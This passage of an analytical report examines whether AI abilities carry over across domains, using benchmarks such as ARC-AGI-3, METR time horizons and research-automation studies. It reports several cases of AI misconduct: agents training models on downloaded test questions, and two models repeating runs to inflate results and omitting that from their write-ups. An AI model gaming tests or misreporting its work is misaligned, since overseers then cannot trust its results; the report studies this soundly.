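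Larger models may have less of this conflict. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) varied the mixture of web pages, code and reference text in pretraining. In models with 240 million parameters, mixtures that raised scores on one test tended to lower scores on related tests, but in models with a billion parameters, scores on related tests tended to rise together. The larger models were also trained on four times as much text, so size may not be the whole explanation. All the models in these experiments are far smaller than leading commercial models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results do not establish how much transfer to expect at that scale.

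### Spending on training environments

Developers know more than outsiders do about transfer in their own models, and their purchases offer some indirect evidence about it. Many buy training environments, which are practice settings with tasks and a way to check the results. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies that sell them. An environment that copies a single website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds to train its models to use the web.

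Total spending on environments is uncertain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions a year with vendors of coding and computer-use environments. Both figures may be right, since the first was only under discussion and the second covers only some suppliers. The six largest Chinese developers are estimated to spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that this sum covers much more than environments.

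Burnham thinks such spending is stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claude's profile is. If maths practice taught a model to order groceries, nobody would need to build a copy of a grocery website. But practising on hundreds of websites might also teach a model a general skill, since a model that practised on only one could learn just its layout. Barber and Denain quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that practice on a wide range of checkable tasks leads models to develop strategies that resemble reasoning.

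Computing costs give developers another reason to spend heavily on training tasks. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives the example of a model that attempts a task 64 times at $7.50 per attempt. The computing costs $480, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs, so it would be unwise to save a few dollars on a badly designed task. Mechanize sells such tasks and therefore has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning holds whether transfer is strong or weak. The spending shows that developers don't get every skill they want through transfer alone, but transfer could still be substantial.

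Some AI researchers reach a similar view by arguing that language models have mostly crystallised intelligence, psychology's term for acquired knowledge and skills, rather than fluid intelligence. On this view, a model can solve new problems in the domains its training covered well but does much worse elsewhere. The results for logic and puzzles fit this view. The gains in programming after maths training fit it less well, although the skills a model acquires could include general ones, such as checking an answer or dividing a problem into parts.

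### Breadth without far transfer

In both the model experiments and the human training trials, practice helps most with the practised task and close relatives of it. But the models practised far more. Yang and colleagues' settings imply about 600,000 attempts (5,000 problems, 8 answers to each and 15 passes through the set). People also rarely lose a large part of their ability in one domain after training in another, as models can.

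A model can acquire breadth one domain at a time. Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Guru on 92,000 problems from six domains and compared it with two models of the same size that other groups had trained mainly on maths. Guru scored 39% on logic-grid puzzles, while the maths models scored 1% or less. It was also well ahead in programming, though the maths models beat it on a standard maths test by 4 and 10 points. On following instructions, which was not one of the six domains, Guru scored 36% and the maths models scored 33% and 37%. The training beyond maths improved Guru's performance in the domains it covered, with little sign of a benefit in others.

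People have too little time to use this strategy on the same scale, and each new specialist has to train from the beginning, whereas a developer can copy a trained model as often as it likes. To use invented figures, if each additional domain cost $1 million, a thousand domains would cost $1 billion, or $10 for each of 100 million users. Cheng and colleagues caution that domains might interfere with one another more as more are added, but training on their mixture of six generally matched or beat training on a single domain.

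Burnham doubts that this approach has any limit in principle. In the contingent world, he expects models to keep improving broadly for as long as developers can afford each improvement. A general score would then still predict performance, but only in the domains that developers cover.

The regulator would therefore learn more from knowing what OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to do than from another security score. Hu and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that training on code alone would make a model better at finance. But banks and traders will pay for financial skill, so developers have a reason to train for it directly, and much of what a lawful trader needs to know would also help a market manipulator.

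## How do models perform on problems unlike those they were trained on?

Outsiders can test a model on problems that its training data probably didn't include, even without knowing what the data contained. They can keep problems secret, write them after the training data's cutoff date, alter familiar tasks, or invent games with unexplained rules. None of these methods is foolproof, because training can prepare a model well for problems that weren't in the data.

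### Secret and recent problems

A secret test set stops a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on similar problems. This may have happened with ARC-AGI, a series of tests from the ARC Prize Foundation. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The test puzzles were secret, but they resembled the public ones. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer could use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles and solve them, then train it on the solutions that pass an automatic check.

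The foundation believes that leading models did get such practice, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of plain numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or saying which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC-AGI does. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025) to 91% for the best entry in the 2026 contest (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). These scores do not show how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from practice.

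Public tests are easier to cheat on. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes an exercise in which AI agents had to train other models to score well on benchmarks. Some agents downloaded the test questions and trained the models on them.

Problems written after a model's training cutoff are useful as tests only for a short time, because newer models may train on them. They may also be harder than the older problems, as with the rebuilt version of ExploitBench. If a model whose training ended before either set was written also does worse on the recent problems, they are probably harder.

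### Altered tasks

Testers can also change one feature of a familiar task, as psychologists did with the rules of bridge. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 on altered tasks such as adding in base 9, where 25 + 36 is 62 instead of 61. GPT-4 managed some of them but did consistently worse than on the usual versions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) added an irrelevant clause to school maths problems, and models' scores fell by up to 65%.

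The models in those studies are long out of date, and the drops are hard to interpret. Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10, but that wouldn't mean they couldn't add. Once the alterations are public, developers can also train on them.

A similar test of recent models uses the strategy game Slay the Spire and its sequel. The player builds a deck of cards and uses it to fight monsters. The first game came out nearly a decade ago, so models' training data probably includes a great deal about it. In *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, Ou and Chen (2026) found that leading models went from barely beating the game to winning over 90% of runs at the easiest setting within months. To find out how much of this success depended on prior knowledge, they also tested models on Slay the Spire 2, which came out in 2026.

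Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, at the hardest settings, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original game and 35% in the sequel, though the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Top human players win an estimated 85% and 95%, respectively.

The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index can be used to adjust roughly for difficulty, because it implies that the gap between two players in log-odds of winning does not depend on how hard the game is. By that measure, Astra trailed the top players by 3.3 in the original and 3.6 in the sequel, so the gap was only slightly wider in the less familiar game. The human figures are only estimates, and the top players had also practiced less at the sequel than at the original.

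An earlier model had more trouble with the new rules. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* describes how one of Anthropic's models handled "doom", an effect that kills an enemy at the end of its turn, after the enemy has attacked. The model sometimes got the timing right, sometimes got it wrong and sometimes wrote that it was confused. It could have noted the uncertainty and watched what happened on the next turn, but it never did.

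Specialised practice still matters more than general ability in Slay the Spire. 8e9f's *Amber Eye* describes a program that learned the game from scratch by playing it about 13.8 million times on a desktop computer over a month. The program won 90 of 100 runs at the hardest setting with one of the game's characters.

### Games with unexplained rules

ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's third test, replaces the grid puzzles with games. Each game has several levels and takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The first level is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned so far.

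The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players would need only basic ideas about objects, space, physics and purposeful movement. They also tried to make every game different. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. To avoid the problem with the earlier tests, the foundation published only 25 games and kept 110 secret. The secret games are harder and have mostly different rules.

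The score depends on how many actions the model takes:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

The human figure comes from people who were also playing for the first time. A model that takes twice as many actions as they did gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, and credit for beating the human figure is capped. The official test also stops a model once it takes five times as many actions as people do. A model that finished every level just within that limit would score about 4%.

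When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, so it was failing to finish most levels, not just playing slowly. The foundation reported that humans could solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it. It left out games that fewer people finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

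Models improved greatly over the next eight months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results below. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports the first perfect score. The other November figures appear in two newsletters by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

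| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, the model loses its private reasoning after every action and keeps only the notes it chose to write down. OpenAI found in July that this setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The adapted setup preserves the reasoning and summarises long records, as OpenAI's own products do. These changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

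Memory made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra as well. In the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including no reasoning. It also took fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize's analysis of Astra's play describes the kind of experimenting that was missing from the earlier model's attempts at Slay the Spire 2. Astra kept notes, in its own shorthand, on the objects and rules in each game. In a separate trial where it could run code, it faced a maze with guards and moving patrols. It wrote one program to find routes, another to predict the patrols, and a third to check those predictions against what happened.

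### Transfer or training for the test

A better memory cannot explain the whole rise, since scores in the standard setup also rose from 0.5% to 79%. Later models must have been better at such games, either because more general training carried over or because developers had trained them on games of this kind.

Developers had the means and a motive to train for the test. The 25 public games show the format, so a company could generate thousands more like them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) notes that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, much as schools coach pupils for the SAT. The foundation tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official results, but it can't be sure of identifying them.

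Purpose-built systems can score high, evidently without broad ability. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. ARC Prize (2026) describes the team's prize-winning entry from an earlier stage, which used a small open model that treated each game as a programming problem. The contest scores are not directly comparable with those from the official tests of commercial models, because the two use different secret games and different conditions.

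Other results suggest that models had much of the necessary ability before September. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. This harness had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. With it, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached 99% on the public games without further training. NVIDIA (2026) similarly reported that its own system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

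These harnesses may, like the hint in the tumour experiment, prompt a model to use skills it already has. But people who can see the public games can also build their own insights into the software. The foundation hired researchers to develop harnesses using only three public games, then tried them on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. Zeng and colleagues also reran the games their system did badly on, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better score.

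The rise most likely has more than one cause. Training in programming and in long tasks with software probably carried over to the games, and some models may also have practised on similar games. Only the developers could say how much each contributed. A fairer test of transfer would use a new, unannounced kind of game, so that no developer could have prepared for it.

The games are also much simpler than most work. ARC Prize points out that they have fixed rules and definite goals, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. In a commodity market, by contrast, other traders react and a failed experiment costs money. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called GPT-6 Astra impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, but said the key unknown was how robustly it can build models of a situation. He expected it to do best where answers are easy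 to check.

Learning within one game is also different from learning over many. Epoch AI had models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, and initially found little evidence that they improved with experience. People who start an unfamiliar job usually get better at it over weeks or months. A model that couldn't improve this way would have to rely on what it knew at the start and what it could work out during each task.

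### Unusual problems in machine learning

Tests can also be unfamiliar because they require new methods or use new data in a familiar field, such as machine learning. WeirdML, for example, is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks. In one task, the model receives 1,000 sets of points. In each set, some points trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The model has to write a program that learns to identify the shapes.

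*WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates each model's time horizon, the time a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It doubled roughly every five months, close to the rate that METR found on more ordinary software tasks. Progress on WeirdML's unusual tasks should have been slower if models improved only on the kinds of task they had practised.

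The horizons are unreliable because no people attempted the tasks. Instead, four AI models estimated how long a researcher would take. The benchmark's creator made separate guesses for three of the tasks, and these were about three to eight times lower. Dividing by those ratios would reduce the 38-hour horizon to between 5 and 13 hours. The creator trusts the trend more than the horizons.

A harder test is to invent a method that experts would consider worth publishing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to devise a new way of training language models. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Both models had finished training before SDPO was published. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time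 and no internet access.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for this. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved about 2%, which was effectively no improvement.

Both models reported results that overstated how well their methods worked. They repeated almost identical training runs, so that a lucky run would make a useless method look good. The best of ten runs will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average by luck alone. Both models identified this problem in their recorded reasoning, but Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

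GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score, but partly by recreating SDPO, and it searched the code it had been given for that name. Its higher score is therefore poor evidence that newer models are more inventive. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments.

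Tests of the newer models did, however, accidentally make the comparison with and without a hint. Knowing the answer helped Astra, but neither model matched the original result. Claude Fable 5 didn't match it either when Epoch AI gave it the paper. The first two models' low scores may therefore reflect trouble carrying out a research project as well as a lack of ideas.

The test is also demanding. Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and published papers leave out most failed attempts. Many human researchers with the same computing time would not have matched SDPO either. Because the test used only one method, it is weak evidence about how models would do on other research problems, even in machine learning.

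### New proofs in mathematics

AI models have shown much more originality in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is intractable in general to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof.

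The model could not have memorised the proof, because none existed. It may still have combined familiar ideas, much as Chase and Simon's chess master relied on familiar patterns in positions he had never seen. Human mathematicians do this too. Moshkovitz's judgment suggests that the model did more than rearrange known arguments. Other results contradicted experts' expectations. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) covers a proof about how quickly a computer can multiply large grids of numbers. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

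These proofs are strong evidence that models can find new solutions in a domain where they have been trained extensively. Mathematicians write down most of what they know, and a computer can check a formal proof, so developers can let a model practise on an enormous number of problems. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that today's models can automate work in any domain where the training data contains adequate knowledge and feedback is exact, but not far beyond. The foundation draws too sharp a contrast with people when it treats human reasoning as independent of domain knowledge. The chemists in Voss and colleagues' study did no better than undergraduates when they had to plan Soviet agriculture.

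A model can be much better at some kinds of problems than others. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. Even when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning, it scored below the estimated human average on the public games. Its mathematical ability did not make the puzzle games easy for it, although GPT-6 Astra largely closed the gap within two months.

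The published proofs also do not show how often models fail. A company can try many conjectures and announce only those that its model settles. This is a good way to do mathematics, but it makes the chance of success on the next problem hard to estimate. That chance matters more in domains where correct answers are hard to tell from wrong ones.

For the regulator, the proofs are most relevant to the parts of market manipulation that can be stated mathematically. GPT-6.2 Astra might well work out how large a purchase it would take to move a price, given assumptions about how other traders respond. Checking those assumptions would require knowledge of the market that a proof can't supply.

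## Does success on tasks that can be checked carry over to open-ended work?

Writing proofs and programs is verifiable work, meaning a quick, automatic test settles whether the result is right. Most professional work is more open-ended and has no such test. It may take years to find out whether a research plan was good, and two competent editors may disagree about the same article. AI models have made their most striking gains on verifiable tasks, and those gains are a guide to other work only to the extent that the underlying ability carries over.

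### Why training favours checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt, and even Yang and colleagues' small experiments involved about 600,000 attempts for each model. A program can grade an answer to a maths problem almost instantly. An expert who spent ten minutes on each attempt would need 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. Experts also disagree, so one might reward an answer that another would not, which makes it harder for the algorithm to identify what works.

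Slow results are a separate problem. A research direction proposed by a model may take a year to evaluate, and by then the developer will have replaced that model. The outcome also depends on luck and on thousands of smaller decisions, so one grade at the end is weak evidence of which decisions were good. Developers can get grades sooner by having another model grade the work against written criteria, but then training rewards whatever that grader scores highly, whether or not the work is good.

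Many tasks fall between the checkable and the open-ended. A developer could grade a trading model by its profit in a simulated commodity market, which takes seconds to calculate. Profit in a real market arrives slowly and depends heavily on luck, and there is no easy way to check whether a regulator would have noticed a manipulative scheme.

If the difficulty of grading limits progress, models should improve fastest on tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and maths. It did not speed up on a version of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. But a computer can grade WeirdML too, so ease of checking can't explain the difference. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on WeirdML's setup, which gives the model no external tools, and adds that there were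 too few early scores to detect a change reliably. Developers' choices about what to train for may therefore matter as much as whether a computer can check the work.

### How to fit a time horizon

The best-known measure of progress on verifiable tasks is the time horizon, which METR introduced in 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it can complete with a given chance of success, and METR usually reports it at 50%. The human time indicates how difficult a task is, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

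METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as its length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an AI agent (a model equipped with tools) then attempts every task six times, and that reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a curve to the results, which has the form

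P = 1 / (1 + (T / H)^k)

- P is the probability that the agent succeeds.
- T is the time the task takes a person.
- H is the agent's 50% time horizon.
- k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

This is the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. If H is two hours and k is 1, the agent should succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, is half an hour.

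The curve averages over tasks that vary a good deal. An agent built on GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between an hour and a half and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its chance of completing a given two-hour task therefore depends on which task it is.

The horizon also depends on the people METR timed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Leaving out failed human attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the typical difference between two people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis,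 because an error that stretches all the human times by the same factor does not change the growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to faster workers, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

METR first estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, gives the doubling time as four months. Doubling every four months makes a horizon 8 times as long after a year, compared with 3.3 times as long at the seven-month rate.

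### Harder tasks and tests of judgement

By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the best models. A curve can locate the 50% point only if the agent fails a fair number of tasks, and METR warned that it could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses a new suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reported that growth on verifiable tasks was still exponential.

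Two of the additions test judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, but also that the designs had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" with newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Both claims can be true only if the bar was lower than being useful to METR.

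The philosophy task shows how awkward such measurements are, because a score for an argument can be checked only against other people's scores, whereas a proof is correct whoever reads it. A model could lose marks because it reasoned badly or because its preferences differed from those of the reference graders. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

An earlier METR study, *Research Update* (2025), comes closer to isolating the effect of how work is checked. METR gave agents real requests for changes to large open-source programs, starting from the code as it stood before a human programmer made each change. It scored the work with automatic tests and also had people judge it as a whole. METR later summarised the result as agents doing substantially worse when people judged the whole. The domain was the same under both methods, so unfamiliar subject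 matter can't explain the drop. Working code can still be badly documented or hard to maintain, and a test that ignores those faults does nothing to discourage them. The agents of 2025 were much weaker than today's, though, so the drop may be smaller now.

### Results from real work

AI companies have begun to publish data on how well agents do the work of in-house researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated how often agents completed tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for two task lengths.

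| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The estimates also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If ease of checking alone determined success, one would expect the opposite order, because a computer can test whether serving code runs fast and gives the right output, while monitoring a training run takes some judgement about what looks wrong. But monitoring may be mostly routine, and serving code has to fit into a large and complicated system, so familiarity and complexity probably matter too.

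OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that high-level planning made up little of the agents' activity.

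In October, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A person who made one small correction would count as contributing, so the 88% is not the AI's failure rate. The lab found no significant speed-up in its overall progress.

Anthropic may be different. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reads METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as showing that progress at the company was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. The assessment explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasons in detail. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that Anthropic's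 researchers might be getting through work ten times as fast.

Even a large speed-up would not show that models are good at open-ended work. Suppose 80% of a researcher's hours go to programming and other checkable work, and AI cuts those hours to zero. The researcher could then finish five times as many projects while still making every judgement alone. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report that found a similar division of labour. Agents updated and sped up old scientific programs, and much of the remaining work was checking that the results were right.

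Tests in which agents do the whole job are more informative. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Each model got one attempt and roughly the information a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading commercial models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on designing informative experiments and interpreting results. None reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The contrast between tasks within one workplace is stronger evidence than a low overall score, because a new employee's first draft might not meet those standards either.

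In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose human-written answers had not yet been published. The agents handled all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions is a very small sample, and the judges may have been harder to satisfy because they knew the answers they had reached themselves. Still, as in Epoch AI's tasks and its test of whether models could invent a training method, the agents could build and run experiments but were much worse at deciding which ones were worth running and what the results meant.

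### How large is the gap between benchmarks and work?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares 80% time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with ones he derives from company data. For matching models, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. For the most capable models available in September, he estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI (a 133-fold difference) and 9 minutes at Google (177-fold).

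Naam is right that a benchmark horizon isn't the length of job a model can take over. METR gives the same warning and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A factor of 177 is a little over two orders of magnitude. But Naam's ratios combine several differences, only some of which concern how well ability carries over.

Naam calculated the benchmark horizons, including the 26.7 hours, from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measuring them, and small changes in the conversion can change the results a lot. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's horizon when the index was launched. GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 169, so at that rate Astra's 50% horizon would be about 32 hours. If a doubling took 7 points, it would be about 15 hours.

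The 80% threshold also magnifies the gap. People at work hand over some tasks that no agent could complete, perhaps because the request is unclear or a necessary file is missing, whereas METR repairs broken tasks when it finds them. Suppose that one task in ten is impossible, whatever its length. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed at 89% of the rest. If k is 1, this halves the 80% horizon but shortens the 50% horizon by only a fifth. If one task in five were impossible, no task would be short enough for an 80% success rate, so the 80% horizon would be zero however capable the agent was.

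At a 50% success rate, the gap looks smaller. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, which suggests a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Astra's is 15 to 32 hours, or roughly 7 to 15 times as long. The comparison is crude because OpenAI's researchers may have used other models as well.

METR and OpenAI probably also base their human times on different people. METR times people who are new to a project and says an insider would be faster. If OpenAI estimated how long its own staff would take, an hour on its scale represents more work than an hour on METR's. If newcomers took three times as long as insiders, for example, a 15-fold gap would shrink to fivefold.

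METR and OpenAI also define success differently. METR checks whether the result passes a test, while OpenAI's figures are for tasks that agents completed without human intervention. Those figures may understate what agents can do, because people may step in when an agent is merely slow. eWeek reports that over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention, so the success rate including assisted tasks was more than twice the unaided rate. The unaided rate could also overstate success if agents left mistakes that nobody noticed.

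Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. The published success rates since March suggest otherwise at lower levels of reliability. If k is 1, the rise from 23% to 46% implies a horizon doubling time of 4.6 months, and the rise from 13% to 35% implies 3.8 months. Both are close to the four months reported for METR's benchmark. The calculation assumes that researchers assigned similar work throughout. The horizon grew faster than this if they handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, and more slowly if they learned to choose tasks that suited the agents.

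The company data therefore support a large difference in level between benchmarks and work, but not a clear difference in growth rate. They are also a limited test of open-ended ability, because much of the work researchers give agents is programming.

### A lag or a lasting gap?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. The opposing view is that open-ended ability is rising too, but later. Its supporters can point to AI's improvement within a year on METR's evaluation-design task. METR has also found similar exponential trends in domains beyond software, at different levels, although a benchmark in any domain needs a way to score answers.

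The two views can describe the same data. In the following invented example, the horizon on open-ended tasks is always exactly one year behind the horizon on checkable tasks, and both double every four months.

| Horizon | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable tasks | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |
| Open-ended tasks | 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| Difference | 7 hours | 56 hours | 448 hours |

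The difference grows 64-fold in two years, while the delay stays the same. If the open-ended horizon had instead grown from 1 hour to 2 and then 4, the delay would have grown from 12 months to 20 and then 28. The delay is therefore a better sign of a lasting gap than the size of the difference.

Measuring the delay would require giving models from several generations the same set of open-ended tasks. Experts would have to grade all the work in one batch, mixed with human work and without knowing who or what produced it, because their standards might otherwise rise as models improved. METR's move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar is too coarse to measure the delay, because it provides only two points on a scale with few steps.

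Evaluators could also test judgement with questions whose answers are known but unpublished, as OpenAI did with 21 experimental results. A harder test would be to describe several research directions that a laboratory had tried and ask a model which one succeeded. Both tests let evaluators check a model's judgement while keeping the answers out of its training data.

A training experiment could show why models get better at open-ended work. Researchers would train one copy of a model only on verifiable tasks, train another partly on work that experts had graded, and compare both on new open-ended tasks. If the first copy improved nearly as much as the second, ability would be carrying over from verifiable tasks without expert grading. If only the second improved, progress on open-ended work would depend on developers paying for expert grades.

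AI companies could afford a lot of expert grading. At $100 an hour, the 50 years of grading would cost $10 million, one-hundredth of what Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on training environments in a year. Money helps less when the result takes years to arrive. A gap between checkable tasks and open-ended work is therefore more likely to last in choosing research directions than in writing reports, which an expert can read and grade the same day.

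## Do dangerous-capability evaluations in one field predict danger in another?

Dangerous-capability evaluations are slow and expensive, and many fields have none. Evaluators would save a lot of work if results in one field reliably predicted results in others. The best-known evidence that this is possible comes from computer security, where Claude Mythos Preview acquired skills that Anthropic had apparently not set out to teach it.

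### Claude Mythos Preview

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, attribute Mythos Preview's security skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, not to explicit security training. In one test, models had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that take advantage of them). Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

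If general improvements caused this leap, Mythos Preview should also have pulled ahead in other fields that depend on them. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), allows a rough check. It compares several closed models with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight (downloadable) model. The table gives some of the scores in per cent.

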